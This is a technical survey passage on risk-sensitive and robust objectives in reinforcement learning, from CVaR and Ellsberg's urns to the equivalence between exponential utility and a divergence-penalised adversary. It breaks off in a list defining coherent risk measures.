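# Risk-sensitive return objectives and robustness to model misspecification in reinforcement learning

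## Chance within a known model and doubt about the model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of choices that earn reward. Most agents aim for the highest total reward on average. But a policy with a good average can still occasionally end in disaster, and the average itself depends on estimated probabilities, which may be wrong. Risk-sensitive objectives address the first problem by giving extra weight to bad outcomes within a model assumed to be correct. Robust objectives address the second by having the agent plan for the worst model in a set of plausible ones.

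The lecture slides *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), which cover both kinds of objective, use pest control on a farm as an example. Each season the farmer decides which pesticide to spray and how much. Profit depends on the weather, which varies from year to year however well the farmer knows the climate, and on how the pests respond to the pesticide, which the farmer may not know. With more seasons of data, the farmer could learn how the pests respond, but the weather would still vary. Each trial takes a year, no reliable simulator exists, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

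### The decision model and its return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and collects a reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. On the farm, the state would include the pest population and the weather, and the reward would be the value of the crop minus the cost of the pesticide.

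A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies prescribe one fixed action for each state. More general ones can use the whole history or choose at random. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an introduction to the field, points out that general policies can be harder to use in practice, because storing a history takes memory and a random choice of medical treatment is hard to explain to a practitioner.

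Running a policy once produces a sequence of rewards, and their total is the return:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, the sum ends at the last step. The return is random because two runs of the same policy can pass through different states. (Grand-Clément uses "discounted return" for its expected value.) Petrik plots three distributions of a season's profit, each with a mean of $1,000. One clusters near that figure, while the others spread across gains and losses of tens of thousands of dollars. An agent that maximises the expected return has no reason to prefer any of the three.

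Expected return does have a great computational advantage. Let $v(s)$ be the best expected return obtainable from state $s$ onward, and let $\bar P$ be the probabilities the agent plans with. Then

$$v(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr).$$

This is the Bellman equation. It breaks a long planning problem into one small choice per state, and a computer can solve it by working backwards or by repeating the calculation until the values settle.

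The probabilities $\bar P$ make up the nominal model, whether or not they are true. The farmer's two troubles correspond exactly to aleatoric variability and ambiguity. Aleatoric variability is the spread in the return that remains even when the agent knows the model exactly. Ambiguity, which much of the literature calls epistemic or model uncertainty, is the agent's ignorance of which model is true.

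Ambiguity matters because, as Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, optimal policies may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of these are far from accurate in many practical problems. Optimisation also introduces a bias, because an agent that compares many policies under an estimated model tends to pick one whose value the model overstates. On average, the chosen policy will therefore perform worse than the model predicts. Ou and Bi (2024) describe this "optimizer's curse" in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* and add that in sequential problems the same mistaken belief does damage at every step.

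### From Knight to Ellsberg's urns

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished chance from doubt in order to explain business profit. Knight used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, from calculation or past statistics, and "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to form such a group. A firm can pool many instances of a measurable risk, as an insurer does, until the total is nearly predictable. Knight argued that only unmeasurable uncertainty can give rise to profit, because a measurable risk does not prevent perfect planning.

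Knight conceded, though, that for a person facing one isolated case, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and acts on it as they would on any other probability.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, disputed this point. His example has two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. The other holds an unknown mix, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Ellsberg reported that most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer the 50–50 urn whether they are betting on red or black.

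No probability of drawing red from the unknown urn can explain both preferences. If red is less likely there than in the 50–50 urn, black must be more likely, so people should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black. Many people choose the known urn even when it has 49 balls of their colour and 51 of the other, so they are not just breaking a tie.

Ellsberg's own evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to colleagues and other respondents, and cited an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman as strong support. The statistician Leonard Savage had set out axioms under which a rational person always acts as if on definite probabilities. The result has force because a number of people who accepted these axioms, including Savage himself, violated them in Ellsberg's bets and stood by their choices after thinking them over.

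Ellsberg used "ambiguity" for a quality of the information behind an estimate, which depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. In an ambiguous situation a person may have a best estimate and still regard a whole set of distributions as reasonable. Ellsberg proposed that such a person scores each bet by

$$\rho\times(\text{expected payoff under the best estimate})+(1-\rho)\times(\text{worst expected payoff in the set}),$$

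where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate.

In a narrower version of the two-urn example, a bet pays 1 on red and 0 on black. The probability of red is 0.5 in the known urn and somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 in the ambiguous urn, with 0.5 as the best estimate. A risk measure is a rule that turns the distribution of a random return into one number. Any risk measure computed at the best estimate gives both urns the same score, because both then have an even chance of paying 0 or 1. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.5 for the known urn and 0.3 for the ambiguous one. A bet on black in the ambiguous urn also scores 0.3, because the probability of black has the same range. The worst-case rule therefore prefers the known urn for bets on either color, which no single probability of red could explain. If the best estimate gets Ellsberg's illustrative weight of $\rho=1/4$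 and the worst case gets the rest, the ambiguous bet scores $0.25\times0.5+0.75\times0.3=0.35$, which is still below 0.5.

Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage objecting that people shouldn't value the ambiguous urn less, because the best estimate already accounts for the bad possibilities and considering them again counts them twice. The cautious bettor replies that an estimate with so little evidence behind it is no basis for a large stake, and that the rule favours bets whose expected payoff changes little across the reasonable distributions. Ellsberg claimed only that nobody had shown such bettors to be mistaken. The follower of Savage would put a prior probability on each candidate model and average over them, which is also difficult in practice for an agent that must compute its decisions. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El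 Ghaoui object that this requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior on the transition probabilities, which is hard to obtain.

The difference between chance and doubt about the model is clearest when draws are repeated. In 100 draws from the known urn, with the ball returned each time, the average payoff will almost always lie between 0.4 and 0.6. In 100 such draws from the ambiguous urn, the average will settle near the true proportion of red balls, which may be 0.3. Pooling the draws removes most of the effect of chance, as Knight expected, but it does not reduce the error in the original estimate of that proportion. The draws are, however, evidence about what the urn contains.

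### Averaging the worst returns

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a common risk measure for risk-sensitive agents. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. At $\alpha=1$ it equals the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

Petrik compares it with simpler risk measures. Variance penalises unusually good returns as well as bad ones. The worst possible outcome is easy to understand but usually far too cautious. Value-at-risk is the return that the agent will reach or exceed with probability $1-\alpha$. It does not measure how low returns can fall below that threshold, so two distributions can have the same value-at-risk even if one has a catastrophic tail.

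Take a farm whose profit for the season, in thousands of dollars, is −10 with probability 0.1, 0 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.6. The mean is 5. For CVaR at level 0.2, collect the worst 20% of the probability. The losing seasons supply 10%, and the other 10% has to come from the break-even seasons. The average is

$$\frac{0.1\times(-10)+0.1\times 0}{0.2}=-5.$$

The calculation uses only part of the break-even outcome. Textbooks often describe CVaR instead as the expected return given that the return is no higher than the value-at-risk. The value-at-risk here is 0, so this description includes all the break-even seasons and gives $-1/0.4=-2.5$, half the true figure. Petrik warns that the description fails for discrete returns in general. Many planning problems have finitely many outcomes, so this error can easily end up in an algorithm.

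A formula that avoids it carries the names of R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, who published it in 2000. For a return $G$ to be maximised,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_{z}\Bigl(z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(z-G)^+\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One can read $z$ as a target. The agent gets credit for the target and pays for the average shortfall below it, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. In the farm example, with $1/\alpha=5$, a target of 0 leaves an average shortfall of $0.1\times10=1$ and a score of $0-5=-5$. Lowering the target to −10 removes the shortfall, but the score is then −10. Raising it to 10 makes the average shortfall $0.1\times20+0.3\times10=5$ and the score −15. The best target is 0, the value-at-risk, and the best score is the tail average of −5.

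A risk-sensitive agent of this kind chooses the policy with the highest $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)$ under the nominal model. For the urns, CVaR at level 0.75 is $0.25/0.75=1/3$ whether the even odds are known or assumed. A guaranteed payment of 0.5 has a CVaR of 0.5, so CVaR distinguishes it from the known urn. The worst-case expected payoff is 0.5 for both the known urn and the guaranteed payment.

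### Planning for the worst model

A robust MDP replaces the single nominal model with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, the set of models the agent guards against. The agent solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}^{\pi}[G],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy. It is convenient to picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst probabilities allowed. If the true model lies in the set, the resulting value is a guarantee: the policy's true expected return cannot be lower. The guarantee covers the average over runs and leaves any single run free to turn out badly.

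Ou and Bi trace such models back to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. The early versions typically bounded the transition probabilities by linear constraints, which made the calculations heavy and often represented statistical error poorly. The modern form dates from two papers that reached print in 2005, one by Nilim and El Ghaoui and the other by Garud Iyengar. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report behind the second, observes that practitioners commonly estimate transition probabilities from historical data and then plan as if the estimates were exact. Iyengar builds the ambiguity set from the data instead, as a confidence region around the estimate, so that the guarantee holds with whatever confidence the designer wants. One such set contains every distribution $p$ over next states whose relative entropy from the nominal distribution $\bar p$,

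$$D(p\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_{s'}p(s')\log\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')},$$

stays below a chosen limit. Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart.

This objective corresponds to $\rho=0$ in Ellsberg's rule, with no separate weight on the best estimate. Ellsberg thought that choosing purely by the worst case would ignore evidence. In a robust MDP, however, evidence still affects the choice through the size of the uncertainty set, which shrinks as data accumulate.

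Everything now depends on how the adversary's choices in different places hang together. An ambiguity set is rectangular when the adversary can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state, or for each pair of state and action. In the state-action case there is one set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ for each pair, and any combination of choices from these sets is allowed. A choice made today, in Iyengar's account, does not limit the adversary's choices later. The minimum over whole sequences of choices then splits into a minimum over the present step and a minimum over the rest, and a robust version of the Bellman equation follows:

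$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr).$$

Suppose that, in one step of the farm example, a season ending with few pests is worth 10 and one ending with many is worth 0, with no immediate reward and no discounting. Years of records show that a long-used pesticide succeeds with probability 0.6. A new product has an estimated success rate of 0.7, but the few trials so far are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The ordinary Bellman equation values the old pesticide at 6 and the new one at 7, so the agent switches. The robust equation values the old one at 6 and the new one at 4, so the agent stays with the old one. Ellsberg foresaw that the rule would often favour current practice over innovations with ambiguous consequences, and that some people would count this against it.

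When the uncertainty set is rectangular only by state, the adversary has a single allowance of error to divide among all the actions in that state. Ou and Bi interpret this as a game in which the adversary must commit before seeing the agent's action, whereas with a state-action rectangular set it can react to that action. Robust policies for state-rectangular sets are generally less conservative. The agent may also gain by choosing at random, because the adversary then has to spread its allowance over several actions.

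Rectangularity makes the model less realistic. If the pests' resistance to a pesticide is one unknown number, that number affects the outcome in every state. A rectangular adversary can instead choose the resistance separately in each state, making the pests resistant in a wet season and susceptible in a dry one. Designers accept this distortion because solving robust MDPs with general ambiguity sets is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

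The true model is also usually fixed over time, while a rectangular adversary may pick different probabilities on each visit to a state. Nilim and El Ghaoui found the version with a fixed model hard to solve over a finite horizon, so they solved the time-varying version, whose worst-case return is never higher and is therefore a safe lower bound. With discounting, the gap between the two worst-case returns goes to zero as the horizon grows, but rectangularity still discards any links between different states.

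The computation is manageable for rectangular sets. Petrik reports that a single Bellman update on an inventory problem with 200 states and actions took 0.04 seconds. The robust update took 1.1 minutes with a general-purpose solver when the set was rectangular by state and action, and 16.7 minutes when it was rectangular by state only. Specialised algorithms cut both times to under a second.

### Where the two objectives meet

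A CVaR agent averages the returns of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs under one model, while a robust agent computes the expected return under each of many models and keeps the lowest. Both reduce to ordinary expected return when $\alpha=1$ and the ambiguity set contains only the nominal model. They can also agree at the cautious extreme, in a problem with finitely many steps and a policy that does not randomise. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR becomes the return of the worst run possible under the nominal model. The robust agent gets the same value if the adversary may redistribute probability freely among the next states that the nominal model allows, because the adversary can then force that run to happen.

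Between the extremes, the relation is less clear. CVaR is a worst-case expected return under a particular limit on how far the probabilities of whole runs may shift, which suggests that training an agent to avoid bad luck also protects it against a faulty model. The example of the two urns suggests otherwise, because the distribution of the return under the nominal model does not show how much evidence supports that model. In 2023, Petrik still listed the unification of risk-averse and robust reinforcement learning as a research question. In practice, the question is when the two objectives lead to the same policy.

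## Exponential utility and the penalised adversary, 1972 to 2009

For exponential-utility objectives, guarding against bad luck leads to exactly the same policy as guarding against a wrong model. In the robust version, an adversary can change the model by any amount but is penalised for each change.

### Exponential utility in a decision process

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, had the agent maximise a certain equivalent in place of the expected return. The certain equivalent is the guaranteed amount that the agent values as highly as the random return. They assumed constant risk sensitivity, meaning that adding a fixed sum to every outcome raises the certain equivalent by that same sum. Exponential utility, $-e^{-\theta G}$, has this property, and its certain equivalent is

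$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G)=-\frac1\theta\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-\theta G}\bigr],\qquad \theta>0.$$

This is the entropic risk of the return, and a larger $\theta$ means greater risk aversion. Many authors define entropic risk with the opposite sign, so that a higher value is worse. In their survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) credit Howard and Matheson with founding and naming the field.

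Take a gamble with a reward of −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is −0.1. With $\theta=2$, the entropic risk is

$$-\tfrac12\log\bigl(0.1\,e^{2}+0.9\bigr)=-\tfrac12\log 1.639\approx-0.247,$$

so the agent would pay up to 0.247 to avoid the gamble, about two and a half times the average loss. As $\theta$ approaches 0 the value approaches the mean, and as $\theta$ grows it approaches the worst outcome, −1. For small $\theta$, entropic risk is close to the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance. At $\theta=0.1$ both come to about −0.105. At $\theta=2$ the approximation gives only −0.19, because the exponential also responds to the skew of the distribution and to all its higher moments.

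The exponential form also makes planning easy. Since $e^{-\theta(r+G')}=e^{-\theta r}e^{-\theta G'}$, rewards already collected multiply every future prospect by the same factor and drop out of the comparison between actions. In a problem with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the agent can therefore work backwards with

$$v(s)=\max_a\;-\frac1\theta\log\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\theta\,(r(s,a,s')+v(s'))}.$$

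Howard and Matheson solved finite-horizon problems by this kind of value iteration. For infinite-horizon problems, they gave a policy iteration procedure that finds the stationary policy (the same rule at every step) with the highest certain equivalent gain per step.

When an agent applies exponential utility to the discounted return, its risk aversion shrinks over time, because the identity $\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(\gamma G')=\gamma\,\mathrm{ERM}_{\gamma\theta}(G')$ implies a risk parameter of $\gamma^t\theta$ at step $t$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about a third of the original risk aversion remains after 100 steps. The agent may therefore act more cautiously in a state on an early visit than on a late one. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, found that optimal policies exist over an infinite horizon but need not be stationary.

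### A game against the disturbance

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found the link between exponential criteria and an adversary. Jacobson studied linear systems with random noise, in which the controller's criterion is the expected exponential of a quadratic function. The best controller is the same as the best strategy in a deterministic game where a second player replaces the noise. The second player cooperates with a risk-seeking controller and opposes a risk-averse one.

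A one-step example contains the main idea. A system is at distance $x$ from its target. The controller applies a correction $u$, normally distributed noise $w$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ follows, and the cost is $\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12(x+u+w)^2$. A controller that minimises the expected cost chooses $u=-x/2$ whatever the size of the noise. A controller with exponential utility acts as if an opponent picked $w$ to maximise

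$$\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12(x+u+w)^2-\frac{w^2}{2\theta\sigma^2}.$$

The last term penalises the opponent for pushing. Stronger noise or greater risk aversion reduces this penalty. If $\theta\sigma^2=\tfrac12$, the controller corrects two thirds of the deviation and the opponent pushes the system back by one third. The best correction now depends on the noise variance, as Jacobson found in the general problem. As $\theta\sigma^2$ approaches 1, the controller cancels the whole deviation. From 1 onwards, the expected exponential cost is infinite, so the criterion can no longer be used to compare corrections. Baras and James (1995), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines*, connected a game of this type with risk-sensitive control for finite-state systems by letting the noise shrink to zero, the limit that leads to H-infinity control.

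### What the adversary pays

The penalty on Jacobson's opponent is quadratic because the noise is normal. In general, the penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, which Iyengar used to build ambiguity sets. Let $\omega$ be a whole run, $\bar P(\omega)$ its probability under the nominal model and a given policy, and $Q(\omega)$ its probability under a changed model. The divergence $D(Q\,\|\,\bar P)$ is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio $Q(\omega)/\bar P(\omega)$ over runs drawn from the changed model. It is infinite if a run is possible under $Q$ but impossible under $\bar P$. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by $w$ gives a divergence of $w^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and dividing this by $\theta$ gives Jacobson's penalty.

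The general result is the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. Srinivasa Varadhan. Grand-Clément gives it in the form for returns:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G)=\min_{Q}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[G]+\frac1\theta D(Q\,\|\,\bar P)\Bigr\}.$$

The proof is short. Define a tilted distribution that gives extra weight to runs with low returns,

$$Q^*(\omega)=\frac{\bar P(\omega)\,e^{-\theta G(\omega)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[e^{-\theta G}]}.$$

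Substituting this into the definition of $D(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$, taking logarithms and dividing by $\theta$ gives, for every $Q$ with a finite divergence from $\bar P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[G]+\frac1\theta D(Q\,\|\,\bar P)=\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G)+\frac1\theta D(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

The last term is never negative and is zero only when $Q=Q^*$. The left side is therefore smallest at $Q^*$, where it equals the entropic risk.

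In the gamble with $\theta=2$, the adversary raises the probability of losing 1 from 0.1 to $0.739/1.639\approx0.451$, so the expected return falls to −0.451. The divergence is about 0.408, and the penalty is half of that, 0.204. Adding the penalty to the expected return gives −0.247 again.

The entropic value is thus higher than the expected return under the adversary's chosen model. What it guarantees is a sliding scale. Rearranged, the formula gives

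$$\mathbb{E}_Q[G]\;\ge\;\mathrm{ERM}_\theta(G)-\frac1\theta D(Q\,\|\,\bar P)$$

for every $Q$ at once. If the true probability of loss is 0.2, the divergence from the nominal model is 0.044, and the guarantee is an expected return of at least −0.269. The actual figure is −0.2. The bound is exact at 0.451 and loose elsewhere. A robust MDP with a fixed ambiguity set gives a firm guarantee inside the set and none outside it, whereas this guarantee weakens gradually as the truth moves away from the nominal model. It disappears altogether if the truth includes an event to which the nominal model gives zero probability.

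Other risk measures have similar forms. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a family in which each utility function has its own divergence measure. Entropic risk differs from the others in how its penalty behaves over time.

### One penalty for every step

The nominal probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities. The adversary may let each transition depend on the whole history $h_t$ so far, but the changed probability is still a product, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a sum over steps. Averaging over runs from the changed model gives the chain rule for the divergence:

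$$D(Q\,\|\,\bar P)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Bigl[\sum_t D\bigl(Q(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The adversary incurs a separate penalty for changing the transition probabilities at each state the run passes through. Earlier penalties don't affect later ones, so the worst transition probabilities depend only on the current state, the action and the time left.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, turned this into a theorem about MDPs. In the notation for returns, an agent with exponential utility over a finite number of steps solves the same problem as one who solves

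$$\max_\pi\min_p\;\mathbb{E}_p^\pi\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\frac1\theta\sum_t D\bigl(p(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\big\|\,\bar P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Osogami counts the two problems as equivalent only if they have the same best action in every state, whatever the parameters of the MDP. The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula one step at a time. At each step the adversary's minimisation gives the same log-sum as the backward recursion for exponential utility, so both problems produce the same values. A companion theorem allows random immediate costs, whose distribution the adversary can also change for an extra divergence penalty. Osogami points out that this second robust problem, which looks hard to optimise, is equivalent to a risk-sensitive one that ordinary dynamic programming can solve.

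Osogami works with costs and writes $\gamma$ for the parameter called $\theta$ here. The published formulas put $\gamma$ in front of the divergence where $1/\gamma$ belongs, but the argument holds with this correction. For the gamble, read as a cost of 1 with probability 0.1, the printed coefficient would give 0.126 instead of 0.247. It would also remove the penalty on the adversary as the risk parameter approaches 0, where entropic risk must return to the mean.

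A per-step penalty does not cap the total divergence. Suppose the gamble comes up ten times independently in one run. The adversary raises the probability of loss to 0.451 each time, the entropic value is −2.47, and the total divergence is 4.08, ten times the earlier figure. An alternative is to cap the divergence of the whole run. Grand-Clément shows that a cap of $\log(1/\alpha)$ gives another risk measure, entropic value-at-risk at level $\alpha$. Under this cap, any divergence the adversary uses in one state is no longer available in another, so the ambiguity set is not rectangular.

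### Risk aversion or doubt about the model

The two agents behave identically, so an observer cannot tell from their behaviour which of the two problems they have. This became a practical question in economics because of a puzzle about share prices. In the US data used in QuantEcon's lecture *Doubts or Variability?*, shares returned about 2.3% a quarter and safe assets about 0.3%. In 2000 the economist Thomas Tallarini showed that a model of a typical consumer could reproduce this gap, but if consumption follows a random walk, the model needs a coefficient of relative risk aversion of around 50. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found coefficients of 50 or 100 in people's investment portfolios, insurance deductibles or wages for risky jobs.

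Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent had meanwhile been modelling people who distrust their own model of the economy. They represented this distrust with a penalised adversary and called the result multiplier preferences. Hansen and Sargent (2010) later applied these preferences to a consumer who must also choose between models. The consumer's pessimism makes the premium for uncertainty rise in bad times.

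Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, used the equivalence to reinterpret Tallarini's coefficient. Tallarini's consumer knows how consumption grows and is extremely averse to risk, whereas theirs has ordinary logarithmic utility and suspects that the growth model is wrong. Both consumers' values satisfy the same recursion, which applies entropic risk to the next period's value, discounts the result and repeats. This discounting keeps $\theta$ constant and the decision rule stationary, though the objective is no longer the exponential utility of one discounted total. With a quarterly discount factor of 0.995, a risk-aversion coefficient of 34.4 corresponds to $\theta=0.005\times33.4\approx0.167$.

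When $\theta$ is read as doubt about the model, people's choices among gambles with known odds can't be used to set its value. Barillas and colleagues instead considered how easily data would distinguish the adversary's worst-case model from the nominal one. Suppose a statistician has 235 quarters of data and picks whichever of the two models makes the data more likely. The detection-error probability is the chance of picking the wrong one, averaged over the cases where each model is true. At 50% the models are indistinguishable, and near 0% they are so easy to tell apart that the consumer has little reason to fear the worst-case model. For the random walk, an error probability of 10% corresponds to the coefficient of 34.4. The worst-case model lowers average consumption growth from 0.495% to about 0.411% a quarter and leaves its volatility unchanged.

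Detection error is also easier to compare across models than the risk-aversion coefficient. If consumption instead fluctuates around a fixed trend, the same 10% detection error corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 168. Risk aversion is supposed to be a personality trait, so it should not change fivefold with the model of consumption growth. At the same detection error, the two growth models imply almost the same asset prices.

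QuantEcon argues that even six decades of data can't dispel doubts of this size, because average growth is so hard to estimate. It describes the worst-case growth rates at error probabilities of 5 to 20% as inside or very near a band of two standard errors around the estimate. But the lecture's own formula puts the worst case 1.7 standard errors below the estimate at an error probability of 20%, 2.6 at 10% and 3.3 at 5%. The coefficient of 50 that Tallarini needed corresponds to an error probability of about 3% and a worst case about 3.8 standard errors below the estimate. Moderate doubt can thus replace a good deal of implausible risk aversion, but matching the whole share premium takes a worst case that the data would usually reject.

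The two readings differ on what would make the consumer better off. On the risk reading, the consumer would give up about 9% of consumption to eliminate ordinary economic fluctuations. On the doubt reading, with the 10% calibration, eliminating them is worth only about 0.25%, and QuantEcon puts the value of removing doubt about the model at about 8.7%. If the adversary faces a cap on total divergence instead of a penalty, asset prices stay the same, but the compensation for doubt doubles (in logarithms) because the consumer's value no longer includes the penalty term. The designer of an agent with exponential utility would face a similar choice. Although the agent's current policy is the same on both readings, the designer would make the process less variable on the risk reading and collect more data on the doubt reading.

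Telling whether an agent doubts its model or simply dislikes losses requires comparing its behaviour across settings. Economists often carry a risk-aversion parameter from one environment to another, but Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, warn against doing this mechanically with parameters for ambiguity and misspecification. In the small gamble, for example, a statistician with ten past observations would err about 8% of the time when trying to tell a loss probability of 0.1 from the adversary's 0.451. With a hundred observations, the statistician would almost never err. Doubt at the level $\theta=2$ is therefore defensible with ten observations but hard to defend with a hundred, whereas more observations give an agent no reason to dislike losses less.

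### Where the adversary may act

Decision theorists asked what patterns of choice imply a penalised adversary. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences*, gave axioms under which a person scores each option by

$$\min_p\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+c(p)\bigr\},$$

where $u$ is utility and $c(p)$ is the cost to the adversary of choosing the distribution $p$. If $c$ is zero inside a set and infinite outside, this is the worst-case rule of a robust MDP. If $c$ is $1/\theta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a best estimate, it is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule.

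Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, showed that the extra condition that singles out the divergence is Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two bets pay the same amount when some event happens, that amount should not affect the choice between them. It is surprising that a theory of doubt satisfies this principle, because it is one of Savage's central axioms and Ellsberg designed his examples to violate those axioms. The theory can satisfy it because, when every bet depends on the same uncertain events, a multiplier agent is indistinguishable from an expected-utility maximiser with a more sharply curved utility function. An observer can detect the doubt only by also offering bets with known odds that the adversary cannot change.

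Ellsberg's urns make this concrete. A bet pays 1 on red, and the best estimate for both urns is one half. If the adversary can change the odds of either urn, then with $\theta=2$ both score

$$-\tfrac12\log(0.5+0.5\,e^{-2})\approx0.283,$$

and the agent doesn't care which urn it gets. If the adversary can change only the unknown urn, the known urn scores 0.5. The unknown one scores 0.283 for a bet on red and 0.283 for a bet on black, which is Ellsberg's pattern.

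An MDP with exponential utility is like the case where the adversary can change both urns. With one $\theta$ throughout, the penalty for changing a transition probability is the same whether the estimate rests on ten thousand observations or on a guess. The equivalence is exact, but the agent does not distinguish chance from ambiguity. Osogami observes that the penalty coefficient could vary between states and actions, which would let a designer set a low penalty where data are scarce and a high one where they are plentiful. The objective would then be a step-by-step combination of entropic risks with different parameters instead of the exponential utility of the whole return, and the designer would have to supply the information about ambiguity from outside the nominal model. Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity and misspecification* takes the separation further, using variational preferences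 to represent both doubt about the prior over a list of models and doubt about whether any model on the list is right.

### Learning from samples

All the formulas above assume the nominal model is known, but a learning agent has only samples from it. Guarantees for exponential criteria in that case came slowly. Earlier results mostly proved that an algorithm would eventually converge to the right answer, without a bound on how long it would take. In *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration*, Mirza, Murthy and colleagues (2026) proved the first such bounds for an agent that learns without building a model, over one endless run, to optimise the long-run average under exponential utility.

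In that setting the Bellman equation becomes multiplicative. With $g$ for the best long-run entropic reward per step and $h(s)=e^{-\theta v(s)}$, it reads

$$e^{-\theta g}\,h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{-\theta r(s,a,s')}\,h(s').$$

This is an eigenvalue problem, in which applying the right-hand side to $h$ must return $h$ times a constant. The classic method applies the operation repeatedly and rescales after each round. The errors shrink when measured as ratios, but sampling noise is additive, and adding a small amount to a value near zero changes the ratio greatly. Mirza and colleagues controlled this by keeping the estimates away from zero. The number of samples their algorithms need to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes about four times the data. By the Donsker–Varadhan duality, the same bounds apply to an agent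 facing an adversary penalised for divergence. The proofs assume that every policy keeps the agent moving among all the states, and they cover tables and linear approximations of the value function but not deep networks.

The constants in these bounds depend on the problem, and the entropic value is hard to estimate when $\theta$ is large because the average of $e^{-\theta G}$ depends most heavily on the runs that the adversary would make more likely. In the gamble, the losing tenth of the samples accounts for 45% of that average when $\theta=2$ and more than 99.9% when $\theta=10$. An agent that has not yet seen a loss would estimate the entropic value of the gamble as 0.

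## Step-by-step risk measures and rectangular robust models, 1999 to 2012

Under exponential utility, the adversary may choose any probabilities but incurs a penalty for each change. In a robust MDP, it incurs no penalty but must choose probabilities from within a set. CVaR also has an adversary restricted to a set, as does a family of risk measures that researchers in mathematical finance defined in 1999. Applying one of these measures at every step is exactly equivalent to solving a rectangular robust MDP, but the adversary becomes very powerful over many steps.

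### Coherent risk measures

Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath listed conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet. In the form for returns, which Grand-Clément uses, a risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if it satisfies four of them:

- Monotonicity: if $G\le G'$ in every outcome, then $\rho(G)\le\rho(G')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(G+c)=\rho(G)+c$ for any fixed sum $c$.
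- Concavity: $\rho(\lambda G+(1-\lambda)G')\ge\lambda\rho(G)+(1-\lambda)\rho(G')$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda G)=\lambda\rho(G)$ for $\lambda\ge0$.

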